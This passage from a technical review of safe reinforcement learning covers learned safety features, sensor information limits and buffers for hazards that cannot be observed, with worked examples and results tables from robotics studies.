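All the versions had an average cost of about 10 because the Lagrange multiplier adjusts until they do, so the feature's benefit appears as a higher reward at the same cost. The last row shows why adding a safety feature to the state is better than replacing the state with it. An embedding trained to capture danger can lose details that matter for the task, such as the distance to the goal.

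On two tasks tested with different limits, the method's advantage grew as the limit became stricter. At limits of 20 or more, the constraint hardly mattered because even an agent that ignored it would have stayed within the limit.

It isn't clear whether this feature is better than the steps-to-cost distribution. Both studies used PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with a limit of 10. Cen and colleagues report much higher rewards, but the two studies used different base algorithms and gave their agents different inputs.

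### Contrastive embeddings

A contrastive method trains an encoder to place similar inputs close together and different inputs far apart. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, label a state unsafe if it violates a constraint or if a single action could lead to a violation, and safe otherwise. For two states whose embeddings are a distance $D$ apart, the loss is $D^2$ if they have the same label and $\max(0,\,10-D^2)$ if they don't. Training therefore pushes states with different labels apart until $D$ is at least $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$.

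The policy does not take this embedding as input. The agent stores the embeddings of up to 100 states in which it took a fatal action, and at each step it compares the current state with ten of them. If the average distance is below 2.5, a second check may replace the proposed action with one that looks safer.

The embedding is meant to limit how often that second check interferes. The check comes from an earlier method that rejects any action with a below-average safety value. Some action is nearly always below average, even in the middle of an empty room, so the earlier method blocks harmless moves and the agent may never find the goal. Doan and colleagues report that applying the check only in unsafe states improved exploration on three grid worlds with lava, where the agent saw the whole map.

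The loss pulls together a cell two steps from the lava and a cell ten steps away because both are safe, so distance in this embedding doesn't measure distance from danger. The embedding gives a one-step warning, which is enough for an agent that can turn away but would come too late for a cart that needs 14 metres to stop.

*Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation* (Yang, Xu and Zhang, 2025) uses contrastive learning to separate the state into one representation for reward and another for cost. The method is for agents that learn only from recorded data and may later face combinations of task and hazard that the data don't contain.

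### Constraints known only from labels on whole runs

All the features so far require the environment to mark the step at which harm occurs, but sometimes a person can only say whether a whole run was acceptable.

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, study safety rules that depend on the recent past and that the agent never sees. In one task, a car may spend at most 3 of any 20 steps outside a zone. In another, a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps must stay below a limit.

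The car's position and its number of recent steps outside the zone are not a sufficient state, even together. A car that has spent 3 of the last 19 steps outside can leave again after one step inside if those were the three oldest steps, but has to stay inside for 17 if they were the three latest. An exact state would need to record which of those 19 steps were outside, and 1,160 patterns obey the rule.

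Low and Kumar instead learn a summary with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that carries a short list of numbers $h_t$ from step to step and updates it with each new state and action. From the state, the action and $h_t$, the model also outputs a probability that the step is safe. The predicted chance that the whole run is acceptable is the product of these probabilities, so a single step with a probability near zero brings the prediction near zero. Training fits this product to the labels.

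The policy and critics then take $h_t$ as input alongside the state. Because $h_t$ carries the information from past steps that the model learned to use for predicting the label, it replaces the exact record of recent steps.

The model learned from about 400,000 script-labelled runs per task and classified 97 to 99 per cent of runs correctly. The researchers then trained policies to obey the rule in at least 90 per cent of runs and judged them by the true rule. Policies that read $h_t$ became safe and still performed well. Hiding $h_t$ worsened the results on the walking robot, the hopping robot and one car task, but the agent still did reasonably well on almost all tasks. Low and Kumar suggest that this may be because the current state often contains traces of the past. An agent without memory can also obey a limit on average speed by never exceeding that limit.

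The study's only outside baseline was unconstrained SAC, which earned more reward but broke the rules. The study therefore doesn't show how much reward the agent lost by having to learn the rule.

### How close learned constraints come to the true cost

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) make that comparison in *TraCeS*. They assume that once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable. In their 12 test tasks, the hidden rule is that the total cost must stay within a budget of 25, with a cost of 0 or 1 at each step. The agent knows neither the costs nor the budget, and gets only occasional labels indicating whether the run so far is still within the rule.

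A GRU with a hidden size of 4 again summarises the past. At each step, the model outputs a factor $q_t$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the predicted chance that the run is still acceptable. If that chance falls from 0.8 to 0.2, $q_t=0.25$. The algorithm treats $-\log q_t$ as a cost and passes it to a standard Lagrangian method. These costs sum to the negative log of the product of the factors, so a target of 90 per cent acceptable runs becomes a limit of $-\log 0.9\approx 0.105$ on the expected total.

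This conversion is cautious because the model can assign a cost of up to 7 to a single step. If each unacceptable run had one such step and acceptable runs had no cost, the limit would allow only 1.5 per cent of runs to be unacceptable, not 10 per cent. Low and Kumar also used this conversion to adjust their multiplier. When they tried the original, looser constraint, the agent missed its safety target on every task.

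The learned cost also differs in shape from the true cost, which is 1 at every harmful step. The learned cost tends to peak around the step at which the run's total cost exceeds 25. The agent therefore needs to know its total cost so far, as it does with the penalties that Jiang and colleagues used, and $h_t$ has to serve as a rough counter. Low and colleagues give $h_t$ to the policy and the cost critic for this reason. Their listed ablations vary the labels, the noise and the budget, but none removes $h_t$ from the policy's input.

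The table compares TraCeS with two Lagrangian versions of PPO that are given the true cost and the budget. The second column gives the higher reward of these two versions, excluding any version whose average cost exceeded 25.

| Task | Reward with true cost | Reward with TraCeS | Ratio | Average cost with TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 | 43.2 | 93% | 16.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 100% | 19.8 |
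| CarCircle1 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 95% | 11.3 |
| CarCircle2 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 102% | 11.9 |
| Ant | 3,313 | 2,885 | 87% | 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 | 2,373 | 79% | 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,357 | 1,611 | 119% | 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 | 2,211 | 82% | 24.1 |

In the four circle tasks, TraCeS nearly matched the methods that were given the cost. In Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, it earned 13 to 21 per cent less reward and also incurred more cost, so a more conservative policy doesn't explain the lower reward. Its lead in Hopper may reflect problems with the other two methods, whose results there varied widely between seeds.

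The two methods that are given the true cost constrain its average, while TraCeS is designed to keep 90 per cent of runs within the budget. The table gives only average costs, so it doesn't show whether TraCeS met that target.

A simpler model that learned a cost for each state and action, plus a budget, went over 25 on average in five of the eight tasks. It lacked both the summary of the past and the step-by-step factors, so the comparison can't show which of the two made TraCeS safer.

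TraCeS needed between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs per task. Each run in these tasks had a label every 20 steps, so Ant's 4,657 runs of 1,000 steps would need about 233,000 labels, on top of the recorded data used to train the model beforehand. A script can supply these labels, but a person can't easily provide so many. Low and colleagues also ran a small study with 100 runs per seed, in which a person marked whether a running robot fell within 150 steps. TraCeS had a higher share of acceptable runs there than both the simpler model and an earlier method that knows the budget. However, a fall is easy to see, and a person would find it much harder to judge whether a robot had just used up a hidden budget.

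## Testing whether the sensors reveal the constraint

A learned safety feature can only reorganise information already in the observations. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied robots whose sensors missed information relevant to the safety constraint. The robots used latent world models, which are networks that compress observations into a latent state and predict how that state will change under a given sequence of actions.

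In one task, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. One version of the robot had only a colour camera, and the other also had an infrared camera, which measures heat. The arm would leave the pan on the hotplate unless a safety filter predicted overheating and took over. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with the infrared camera, but in only 3 of 20 without it.

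Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap because the colour camera does not reliably show whether the wax is currently too hot. They also simulated a vehicle that had to leave a hot area before overheating. Colour images showed burn marks only after the vehicle left, and the colour-only policy learned to stay in the hot area, where its images never showed damage.

In the other task, the arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, without spilling any. This task had a prediction gap because a colour camera can detect a spill but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger can help reveal that. In 50 runs with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20 per cent for over half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch made this error only once.

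### Mutual information

A designer can look for an estimation gap before building any controller, by measuring how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about a safety label $Y$. The uncertainty in the label is its entropy, $H(Y)=-\sum_y\Pr(y)\log_2\Pr(y)$, in bits. If $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after the observation, the mutual information is

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

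Suppose 10 per cent of a robot's states are unsafe, and an alarm is right 90 per cent of the time in both safe and unsafe states. Before the alarm is read, the uncertainty about whether the state is safe is 0.469 bits. The alarm sounds 18 per cent of the time, and the state is then equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. When the alarm is silent, the chance that the state is unsafe is 1.2 per cent, which leaves 0.095 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.258 bits, so the mutual information between the alarm and the state's safety is 0.211 bits, or 45 per cent of the original uncertainty.

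Accuracy is a poor test of a sensor when most states are safe. If 90 per cent of states are safe, an alarm that never sounds is right 90 per cent of the time, but its output has zero mutual information with whether the state is safe.

For camera images, nobody can calculate $H(Y\mid X)$ exactly. Kim and colleagues instead trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the output of the world model's encoder. No classifier can have a lower expected log loss than $H(Y\mid X)$, so $H(Y)$ minus the probe's loss estimates a lower bound on the mutual information. The table gives this estimate as a share of $H(Y)$. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states.

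| Task and observation | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax: colour | 0.22 | 87% | 63% |
| Wax: infrared | 0.80 | 97% | 98% |
| Wax: both | 0.85 | 98% | 99% |
| Rice: colour | 0.96 | 99% | 99% |
| Rice: touch | 0.22 | 84% | 69% |
| Rice: both | 0.97 | 99.5% | 99% |

The wax results correctly identify the weak sensor, but the rice results would mislead a designer choosing a sensor. On rice, colour scores almost perfectly and touch adds almost nothing, because the label marks whether rice has already spilled, which the camera can see. Finding a gap in what the sensors can predict requires a label that marks whether a spill is coming.

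A low score can also be misleading, because the probe may be too simple to find the information, or the information may be spread over several readings. For example, one position reading reveals little about a cart's speed, but the value its safety filter needs is functionally observable, meaning it can be reconstructed from a series of position readings.

### Predicting the outcome of a plan

Kim and colleagues' second test was a rollout. They gave each world model three steps of real observations, followed by the actions for the next 16 steps but no further observations. They then compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones. These error rates follow from their results:

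| World model | Unsafe outcomes missed | Safe outcomes wrongly predicted unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Wax: colour | 18% | 17% |
| Wax: colour and infrared | 20% | 0.4% |
| Rice: colour | 6% | 0.4% |
| Rice: colour and touch | 6% | 0% |

In the wax task, the colour-only model missed no more failures than the other model, but it raised far more false alarms. In one example, it predicted overheating even though the arm was lifting the pan. This helps explain why the filter left the pan where it was, because the filter can't identify lifting as the safer action if the model predicts the same danger for lifting and waiting.

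The two models' overall results on rice barely differed, although the models behaved very differently before real spills. They disagreed on only about 1 per cent of the test samples, and the model with touch was right on three quarters of those. Most samples were probably easy, with the bottle either barely tilted or already spilling. A more sensitive test would start each rollout just before a movement that might cause a spill.

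### Making do without the sensor

For the wax task, a third world model received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well during training. The robot therefore needed the infrared camera only while collecting training data. With the new filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The F1 score of the rollouts (a combined measure of both kinds of error) rose from 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the model that received infrared.

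The share of uncertainty removed by the colour images stayed low, at 0.15. The robot had learned that lifting helps but still couldn't tell when to lift. On a scale where 0.75 counts as overheated, the filter with infrared intervened at an average of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07), and the new filter at 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21). A filter that always lifted the pan immediately would also have had a perfect lift rate, so the trials are better evidence about the choice of action than about its timing.

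For the rice task, they changed the threshold for stopping a pour, not the models. For each model, they took the highest spill probability it predicted before each of 50 real spills, and set the threshold so that only about 12 per cent of these probabilities fell below it. This is a form of conformal prediction, which gives a guarantee if new runs resemble the ones used for calibration. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

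With these calibrated thresholds, each robot spilled in 7 of 50 runs with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the robot with touch poured in 60 per cent of runs and the colour-only robot in 18 per cent. To be as safe as the robot with touch, the colour-only robot had to refuse many more harmless pours.

### Limits on every possible controller

When a controller fails, its sensor may still be adequate, since a better network or more training might succeed. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives a limit that applies to every controller with a given sensor.

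Take a robot that makes one decision and either succeeds or fails. Let $q$ be the best chance of success without using the sensor, and let $I(o;s)$ be the mutual information between observation and state. Any controller that does better than $q$ has a chance of success $p$ that satisfies

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \le\ I(o;s)$$

To see why, we can replace each observation with one from an unrelated run. The controller can then succeed with probability at most $q$. The left side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, here between success with probability $p$ and success with probability $q$. Restoring the real observations can change the distribution of outcomes by at most the information they carry about the state.

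Suppose a gap in a wall is equally likely to be on the left or the right, so $q=0.5$, and a sensor identifies the correct side 90 per cent of the time. The sensor provides 0.531 bits, and the largest $p$ that satisfies the inequality is 0.9. No controller can exceed this value, and one that follows the sensor achieves it.

The bound is often looser than this, because $I(o;s)$ counts all information about the state, including information that doesn't help the robot. Suppose the state also includes the colour of the wall, which is equally likely to be red or blue, and the sensor reports it perfectly. The information rises to 1.531 bits and the bound on $p$ becomes 1, though the robot is no better at finding the gap. A high bound therefore doesn't show that a sensor is good enough, although a low one can rule it out. To avoid loosening the bound in this way, a designer should leave variables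 that don't affect success out of the state.

Majumdar and colleagues applied the method to a robot that uses a noisy depth sensor to choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles. They showed with 95 per cent confidence that no controller using a 5-ray sensor can avoid a collision more than 79 per cent of the time. A neural network using a 50-ray sensor avoided collisions about 86 per cent of the time, so the denser sensor is better for this task than the 5-ray sensor with any controller. If the limit on collisions were 10 per cent, then by this bound no controller could meet it with the 5-ray sensor. Some controller might meet it with the 50-ray sensor, but the neural network, which collided about 14 per cent of the time, did not.

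The bound can be extended to several steps by working backwards through every possible sequence of actions, which limits it to short tasks with a finite set of actions. In a five-state grid with lava, a fixed sequence of moves reaches the goal from every starting state and earns 3.425 on average. When the sensor gives pure noise, the upper bound is 3.5. A poor sensor is therefore no obstacle in this task.

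### A bound that accounts for good control

The multi-step version measures the sensor's information as if its readings were not used to control the robot. This overstates what the sensor can provide, because a well-controlled state varies less. With a sensor noise variance of 1, a reading carries up to $\tfrac12\log_2(1+15)=2$ bits if the state varies around its target with a variance of 15, but at most half a bit if good control cuts the state's variance to 1.

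Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, use this to tighten the bound. They work with a cost to minimise. Let $J(u)$ be the random total cost of a fixed action sequence $u$, and let $\bar I$ be the most information the sensor could provide over the run, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The lowest expected cost $J^*$ that any controller can achieve then satisfies

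$$J^*\ \ge\ \sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{\inf_u\Big(-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta J(u)}\big]\Big)-\frac{\bar I}{\beta}\Big\}$$

The first term is an average cost that gives extra weight to low-cost runs, and this extra weight grows with $\beta$. The second term allows for what the controller could gain from the sensor. If the sensor provides no information, the best bound is the average cost of the best fixed plan.

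To find $\bar I$, one guesses a cost, calculates how much information a controller with that cost could receive, and puts this into the formula. If the resulting bound is higher than the guess, no controller can achieve the guessed cost. The improved bound is the lowest guess that this test does not rule out.

The first test used a one-dimensional linear system whose optimal cost is known. The bound reached half of the optimal cost when the sensor noise had a standard deviation of about 2, and over 80 per cent at about 10. But without control, the system's state has a standard deviation of only about 0.32, so sensors that noisy are nearly useless and feedback hardly matters. The bound is much weaker for good sensors. In the other test, a simulated car followed a figure of eight using noisy position readings, with its heading hidden. At the lowest noise level, the bound was about 10 per cent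 of the cost of a practical controller. Without the improvement, the bound was negative and therefore uninformative, since the cost can't be negative.

If $J$ is the safety cost and the bound exceeds the budget $d$, no controller with that sensor can meet the expected constraint. However, the improved version requires a cost that keeps growing as the state moves away from its target, which excludes a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

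### How much information an unstable system needs

Some systems move away from their target unless a controller keeps correcting them. If the state doubles at every step, so does any uncertainty about it, and the sensor has to supply at least 1 bit per step to keep up. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, prove the general version for linear systems with any memoryless sensor, including nonlinear ones. To keep the mean square of the state or of the estimation error bounded, the sensor must supply new information about the unstable part of the state at a rate of at least

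$$R_{\exp}=\sum_{|\lambda_i|\ge 1}\log_2|\lambda_i|$$

bits per step, where the $\lambda_i$ are the system's eigenvalues, the factors by which its different modes of motion grow or shrink at each step.

An older result sets the same threshold for a controller that receives measurements over a slow communication link. An engineer can design a better code for such a link, but *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sensor's "code" is fixed by physics.

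The theorem also gives a practical test for sensors with additive noise. Suppose a sensor for the doubling system limits its signal to between −1 and 1, then adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.5. The variance of its readings is at most 1.5, three times the noise variance, so each reading carries at most $\tfrac12\log_2 3\approx 0.79$ bits. This is less than the required 1 bit, so no controller using this sensor can keep the state's mean square bounded, and therefore none can keep the state within fixed limits forever.

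Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the system can satisfy a constraint. Suppose the doubling system has a sensor that never saturates, with Gaussian noise of 1 metre. The error in the best possible prediction of the next position has a standard deviation of at least $\sqrt3\approx 1.7$ metres. The mean square stays bounded, but a system that must stay within 1 metre of its target will break that limit at least 56 per cent of the time.

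For a cart on a flat track, both eigenvalues are 1, so $R_{\exp}=0$ and the theorem requires no information, even though the cart can still hit a wall. Li and colleagues also give conditions under which slightly more information than the minimum is enough to bring the estimation error to zero, but only for systems without disturbances. These conditions also concern the mean square rather than a limit on the state.

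### Information before commitment

A sensor that eventually reveals everything doesn't help if it does so too late. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies agents that don't know which of several models describes their system and must be safe under all of them. Commitment is the first action after which the agent has no safe way to continue under some model that is still plausible. Only observations made before that action can justify it, because the observation it produces arrives afterwards.

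In his braking example, a car makes repeated runs towards a wall. On each run it chooses a speed, starts braking as hard as it can at a distance of 1 from the wall, and takes a noisy measurement of its deceleration. The braking strength $\theta$ lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. As with the earlier cart, the stopping distance is $v^2/(2\theta)$, so a speed of 1 is safe for any $\theta$ in that range. If $\theta$ is actually 1, the car could safely go at 1.41.

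Choosing a speed of 1.41 on the first run would be risky because a car with weaker brakes couldn't stop in time, and the weakness would show only during braking, when it would be too late to choose a lower speed. A run at a speed of 1 measures the brakes just as well and can be repeated any number of times. Saligrama's controller always uses the low end of a confidence interval for $\theta$. With the settings in his simulation, its speed rises to about 1.27 after 100 runs and 1.37 after 1,000. None of the 20,000 simulated cars hit the wall in 5,000 runs each.

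A car that uses its average measurement instead drives too fast on half its runs, however much data it has, because the average is as likely to be too high as too low. By the eleventh run, the chance that it has hit the wall at least once is 82 per cent.

Some systems can't be tested without risking part of the safety budget. Another of his examples is a device that earns a reward of $u$ per step for a command $u$ between 0 and 1. If the device is worn, each command also uses $u^2$ of a thermal safety budget of 2, while a healthy device uses none. The sensor measures only the current rate of wear, which is $u$ for a worn device and 0 for a healthy one, with a noise of 1.

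The agent's squared commands can add up to at most 2 before it exceeds the worn device's budget, so it can collect at most 1 nat of evidence by then, however long it waits. It would need about 14 nats to keep the chance of wrongly treating a worn device as healthy below one in a million. Over 1,000 steps, an agent could earn 1,000 on a healthy device, but at most 45 if it stays within the worn device's budget. By Saligrama's theorem, every controller that is safe on both devices, whatever algorithm learned it, loses at least 176 on average when the device is healthy.

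The agent can tell whether the device is worn if its sensor measures the remaining budget, with the same noise, instead of the rate of wear. It first runs a short test that would use 1 unit of a worn device's budget, then sets the command to zero and keeps reading. The remaining budget is now 1 if the device is worn and 2 if it is healthy. Each further reading adds half a nat of evidence, so the agent has the 14 nats it needs after about 28 readings. For this agent, a noisy reading of the remaining budget is therefore far more useful than the rate sensor's equally noisy readings of the cost of each step.

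Partial information can help too. In a third example, one of eight components is faulty, and the agent can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds before it has to act. It seldom identifies the faulty component with enough confidence, but it can narrow the possibilities to 3.6 components on average and protect only those. This raises its reward per step from 0.16 to 0.39, compared with 1 for an agent that knows which component is faulty.

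These limits apply when the agent must keep the probability of any violation very low under every plausible model. A constraint on total or average cost can be easier to satisfy, because the agent may use some of the allowed cost to find out which model is true.

### Comparing candidate observations

For a designer choosing between sensors or sets of inputs for one task, these tests fit together as follows:

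1. Record runs with all the candidate sensors at once, plus any extra sensor needed to label violations correctly. Give every step two labels, one for a violation now and one for a violation within the time the agent needs to react.
2. Estimate the mutual information between each candidate and both labels on held-out runs, first from single readings and then from short windows. If only the window scores well, the agent needs memory. How long a window it needs depends on filter stability.
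3. Test each candidate's predictions on rollouts that start shortly before a possible violation. Count missed violations and false alarms separately, and look closely at cases where the candidates disagree.
4. If the sensor's noise is known, calculate the best safety that any controller could achieve with it. Reject the sensor if that falls short of the constraint.
5. For each hidden fact, find the last action from which the agent can still back out under every plausible value. Repeat the tests using only observations from before that action.
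6. Train a controller for each remaining candidate with the same algorithm and amount of data. Calibrate them all to the same violation rate on separate runs, as in the rice task, then compare how well they do the task. A difference at this stage may come from the algorithm, unless one controller beats the theoretical limit for another sensor.

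## Staying safe when the hazard cannot be observed

Sometimes no available sensor can detect the hazard, or the designer cannot add one to an existing robot. The designer can still use knowledge of the hazard during training, because the reward and cost can depend on facts the agent never observes.

### A buffer learned from the reward

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it can't see. Its policy receives nine numbers, three each for the hand's position, the hand's velocity and the goal's position. The pillars' usual positions are the same in every episode, so the policy can learn them by trial and error. But each pillar drifts at random by up to 15 mm either way, and the policy has no memory. The pillars had a radius of 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in testing.

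For comparison, Hao trained another version that also observes four numbers per pillar, which brings the whole observation to 17 numbers. The four are the two horizontal offsets from the hand to the pillar's centre, the clearance (the horizontal distance from the hand to the pillar's surface), and the height of the pillar's top relative to the hand.

The simulator lets the hand pass through pillars, and the basic reward subtracts 0.2 for every step the hand spends inside one. Outside the pillars this penalty is zero, whether the clearance is 1 mm or 50 mm. The reward also subtracts a small amount for every step, so the best path is the shortest one that avoids the pillars, and it skims their surfaces. If the pillars then get wider, the same path runs through them.

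Hao's remedy is a penalty that begins before contact. With $m_i$ as the clearance from pillar $i$ in millimetres, it is

$$1.5\sum_{i:\,m_i<80}\left(\frac{80-\max(m_i,0)}{80}\right)^2$$

and it applies while the hand is below the top of the pillars. One pillar adds a penalty of 1.5 per step at its surface, 1.16 at a clearance of 9.6 mm, 0.24 at 47.9 mm and nothing from 80 mm outwards. The simulator knows where the pillars are and can calculate this penalty, although the policy can't.

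At the training radius, the arm's smallest clearance during a run averaged 47.9 mm with the proximity penalty and 9.6 mm without it. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal without touching a pillar, averaged over 30 seeds.

| Pillar radius | Without proximity penalty | With proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
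| 45 mm | 22.8% | 94.3% |
| 50 mm | 17.2% | 93.5% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

For a given goal, the arm follows the same path whatever the pillars' radius, so each extra millimetre of radius reduces the clearance by a millimetre. At a radius of 55 mm, the average clearance falls to 22.9 mm, and 5.3 per cent of runs end in a collision. The policy has learned to keep a fixed distance from the pillars' usual centres, which happens to be large enough for most of the pillars in the test.

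The buffer also lengthens paths by about 19 per cent, from 0.48 to 0.57 metres. Even at the training radius, the arm fails to reach 5.7 per cent of the goals, mostly at the far edge of the goal area, and Hao did not find out why.

### Larger penalties and visible pillars

A simpler idea is to increase the collision penalty. Hao raised it from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, without the proximity penalty, and trained ten seeds at each level. With a penalty of 5, the average clearance was 9.9 mm and safe success at the largest radius was only 8.8 per cent. With a penalty of 10, these rose to 17.3 mm and 18.0 per cent. A larger penalty is still zero everywhere outside the pillar. The drift may explain why the penalty of 10 had some effect, since a path within 15 mm of a pillar's usual surface sometimes leads to a collision.

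Showing the arm the pillars did not solve the problem either. This table gives the share of runs with a collision:

| Policy | 30 mm | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillars hidden, no proximity penalty | 6.5% | 66.7% | 90.4% |
| Pillars visible, no proximity penalty | 13.5% | 58.2% | 83.1% |
| Pillars hidden, proximity penalty | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Pillars visible, proximity penalty | 0% | 0% | at most 1.2% |

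The differences between the first two rows are not statistically significant. An agent needs a reason to use what it observes, and Hao suggests that a detour may not have been worthwhile when the penalty for a step inside a pillar was only 0.2. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how much seeing the pillars would help an arm with a strong incentive to avoid them.

A conventional planner given the hidden information, the pillars' positions and radius, never hit a pillar and kept a clearance of about 49 mm at every radius. It reached 90 per cent of the goals, about as many as the learned policy, but its paths were more than twice as long.

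The size of the buffer depends on the weight of the proximity penalty. Halving the weight cut the clearance to 25 mm and safe success at the largest radius to 52 per cent. Doubling it raised the clearance to 68 mm, but three of the ten arms never learned to reach the goal.

The effect persisted with two other learning algorithms, but all the evidence comes from one simulated task with a fixed layout. The arm would have no basis for avoiding a pillar that had been moved. The simulation also ignores collisions with the rest of the arm. Hao did not compare the method with constrained reinforcement learning or with training on pillars of random sizes, the obvious alternative if the designer knows the range of sizes in advance.

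### A larger buffer where simulators disagree

Hao's penalty requires the designer to know what the hazard is, but often the designer knows only that the simulator is wrong somewhere. A common response is domain randomisation, which trains the agent in many simulators with different values for quantities such as friction. This limits only the average cost over the simulators, so a robot whose real environment resembles the highest-cost simulators can still go well over its cost budget.

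As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a buffer to the cost to allow for this. At each step, several simulators predict the next state from the same state and action, and the training cost becomes

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

where $v$ is the variance of the predictions, added up over the components of the state. (Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier.) If three simulators predict that a braking robot will be at 9, 10 and 11 metres, the sample variance is 1 and the cost rises by $\lambda$. If they all predict 10 metres, nothing is added. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations in which the hidden quantity makes a large difference.

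As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the budget with the enlarged cost also meets it in the real world, provided the added term is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. They also report that policies trained this way met their constraints on two real robots without further training. However, disagreement can only reveal errors that differ between simulators. If every simulator leaves out the same patch of ice, their predictions will match and $v$ will be zero. Zaccaria and colleagues' tightened cost limit is a similar buffer, but it allows for forgotten history rather than simulator errors.

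### Inferring the hidden quantity during an episode

A fixed buffer must be large enough for the worst case the designer wants to cover. An agent that can estimate the hidden quantity as it acts can use a smaller buffer when conditions are good. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to simulated robots whose gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction change at random between episodes.

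The agent never estimates these five quantities by name. Instead, a set of networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$, trained beforehand on 1,000 recorded episodes, provides building blocks for predicting motion:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

During an episode, the agent uses least squares to fit the coefficients $b_i$ to the transitions it has seen so far. If one building block described motion on ice and another motion on rubber, coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7 would describe a floor in between, although the real building blocks have no such simple meaning. The policy receives the coefficients as extra inputs, so this is another form of state augmentation.

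A shield uses the same coefficients to check actions when the robot is near an obstacle. It samples several actions from the policy and predicts how far each would leave the robot from the nearest obstacle. It then subtracts the required distance and twice a bound on the prediction error. The shield updates this bound from recent errors, so the buffer grows when predictions get worse. For example, if the predicted distance is 0.5 metres and the required distance is 0.2, an action passes with 0.1 metres to spare when the error bound is 0.1, but fails when the bound is 0.2.

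Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most $\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds its bound and $\bar\epsilon$ is how often the shield finds no safe action. They set $\delta$ to 2 per cent. If the shield finds no safe action 5 per cent of the time, the limit is 6.9 per cent. This is fairly loose, since one unshielded baseline had violations on only 0.6 to 2.5 per cent of steps.

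The baselines receive the true hidden parameters as inputs. The table compares Lagrangian PPO with these inputs to a version that has to infer the hidden dynamics but has the shield and an extra training term that discourages costly actions. The figures come from the end of training, with three seeds and ten sampled actions per check.

| Task | Return: true parameters | Return: inferred, with shield | Violations: true parameters | Violations: inferred, with shield |
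|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 18.20 | 18.38 | 3.35% | 2.86% |
| Point-Button | 10.83 | 10.18 | 2.94% | 2.87% |
| Point-Push | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.15% | 0.92% |
| Point-Circle | 30.90 | 27.34 | 13.38% | 2.42% |
| Car-Goal | 15.85 | 16.87 | 3.36% | 3.79% |
| Car-Button | 8.62 | 7.62 | 3.58% | 3.35% |
| Car-Push | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.14% | 1.12% |
| Car-Circle | 11.48 | 10.15 | 2.57% | 1.01% |

The version without the true parameters had fewer violations on seven of the eight tasks. But the extra training term alone, at the same strength, did better than the combination on six of them, so these figures don't show that the shield made the agents safer. With RCPO, another Lagrangian method, the shielded version had fewer violations than the baseline on two to seven tasks, depending on how many actions the shield sampled.

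The evidence for the inference itself is stronger. When Kwon and colleagues changed only the policy's input, the coefficients often worked about as well as the true parameters. The predictions were also about as accurate as those of networks given the parameters. In tests with parameters outside the training range and extra obstacles, the full method combined high returns with few violations, while CPO and Sauté RL stayed safe but had lower returns.

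This approach works because friction and mass affect how the robot moves, and the robot observes its own motion. In Hao's task, the pillars' radius affects nothing the arm observes, even when its hand passes through a pillar. The mutual information between the radius and the arm's whole history is therefore zero, so memory would not help. Kwon and colleagues' robots can also see the obstacles, and only the dynamics are hidden. Even so, the shield needs the first 100 steps of each episode to calibrate its error bound. A robot that must brake on an unknown surface before then still needs a buffer chosen in advance.

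### Critics that see more than the policy

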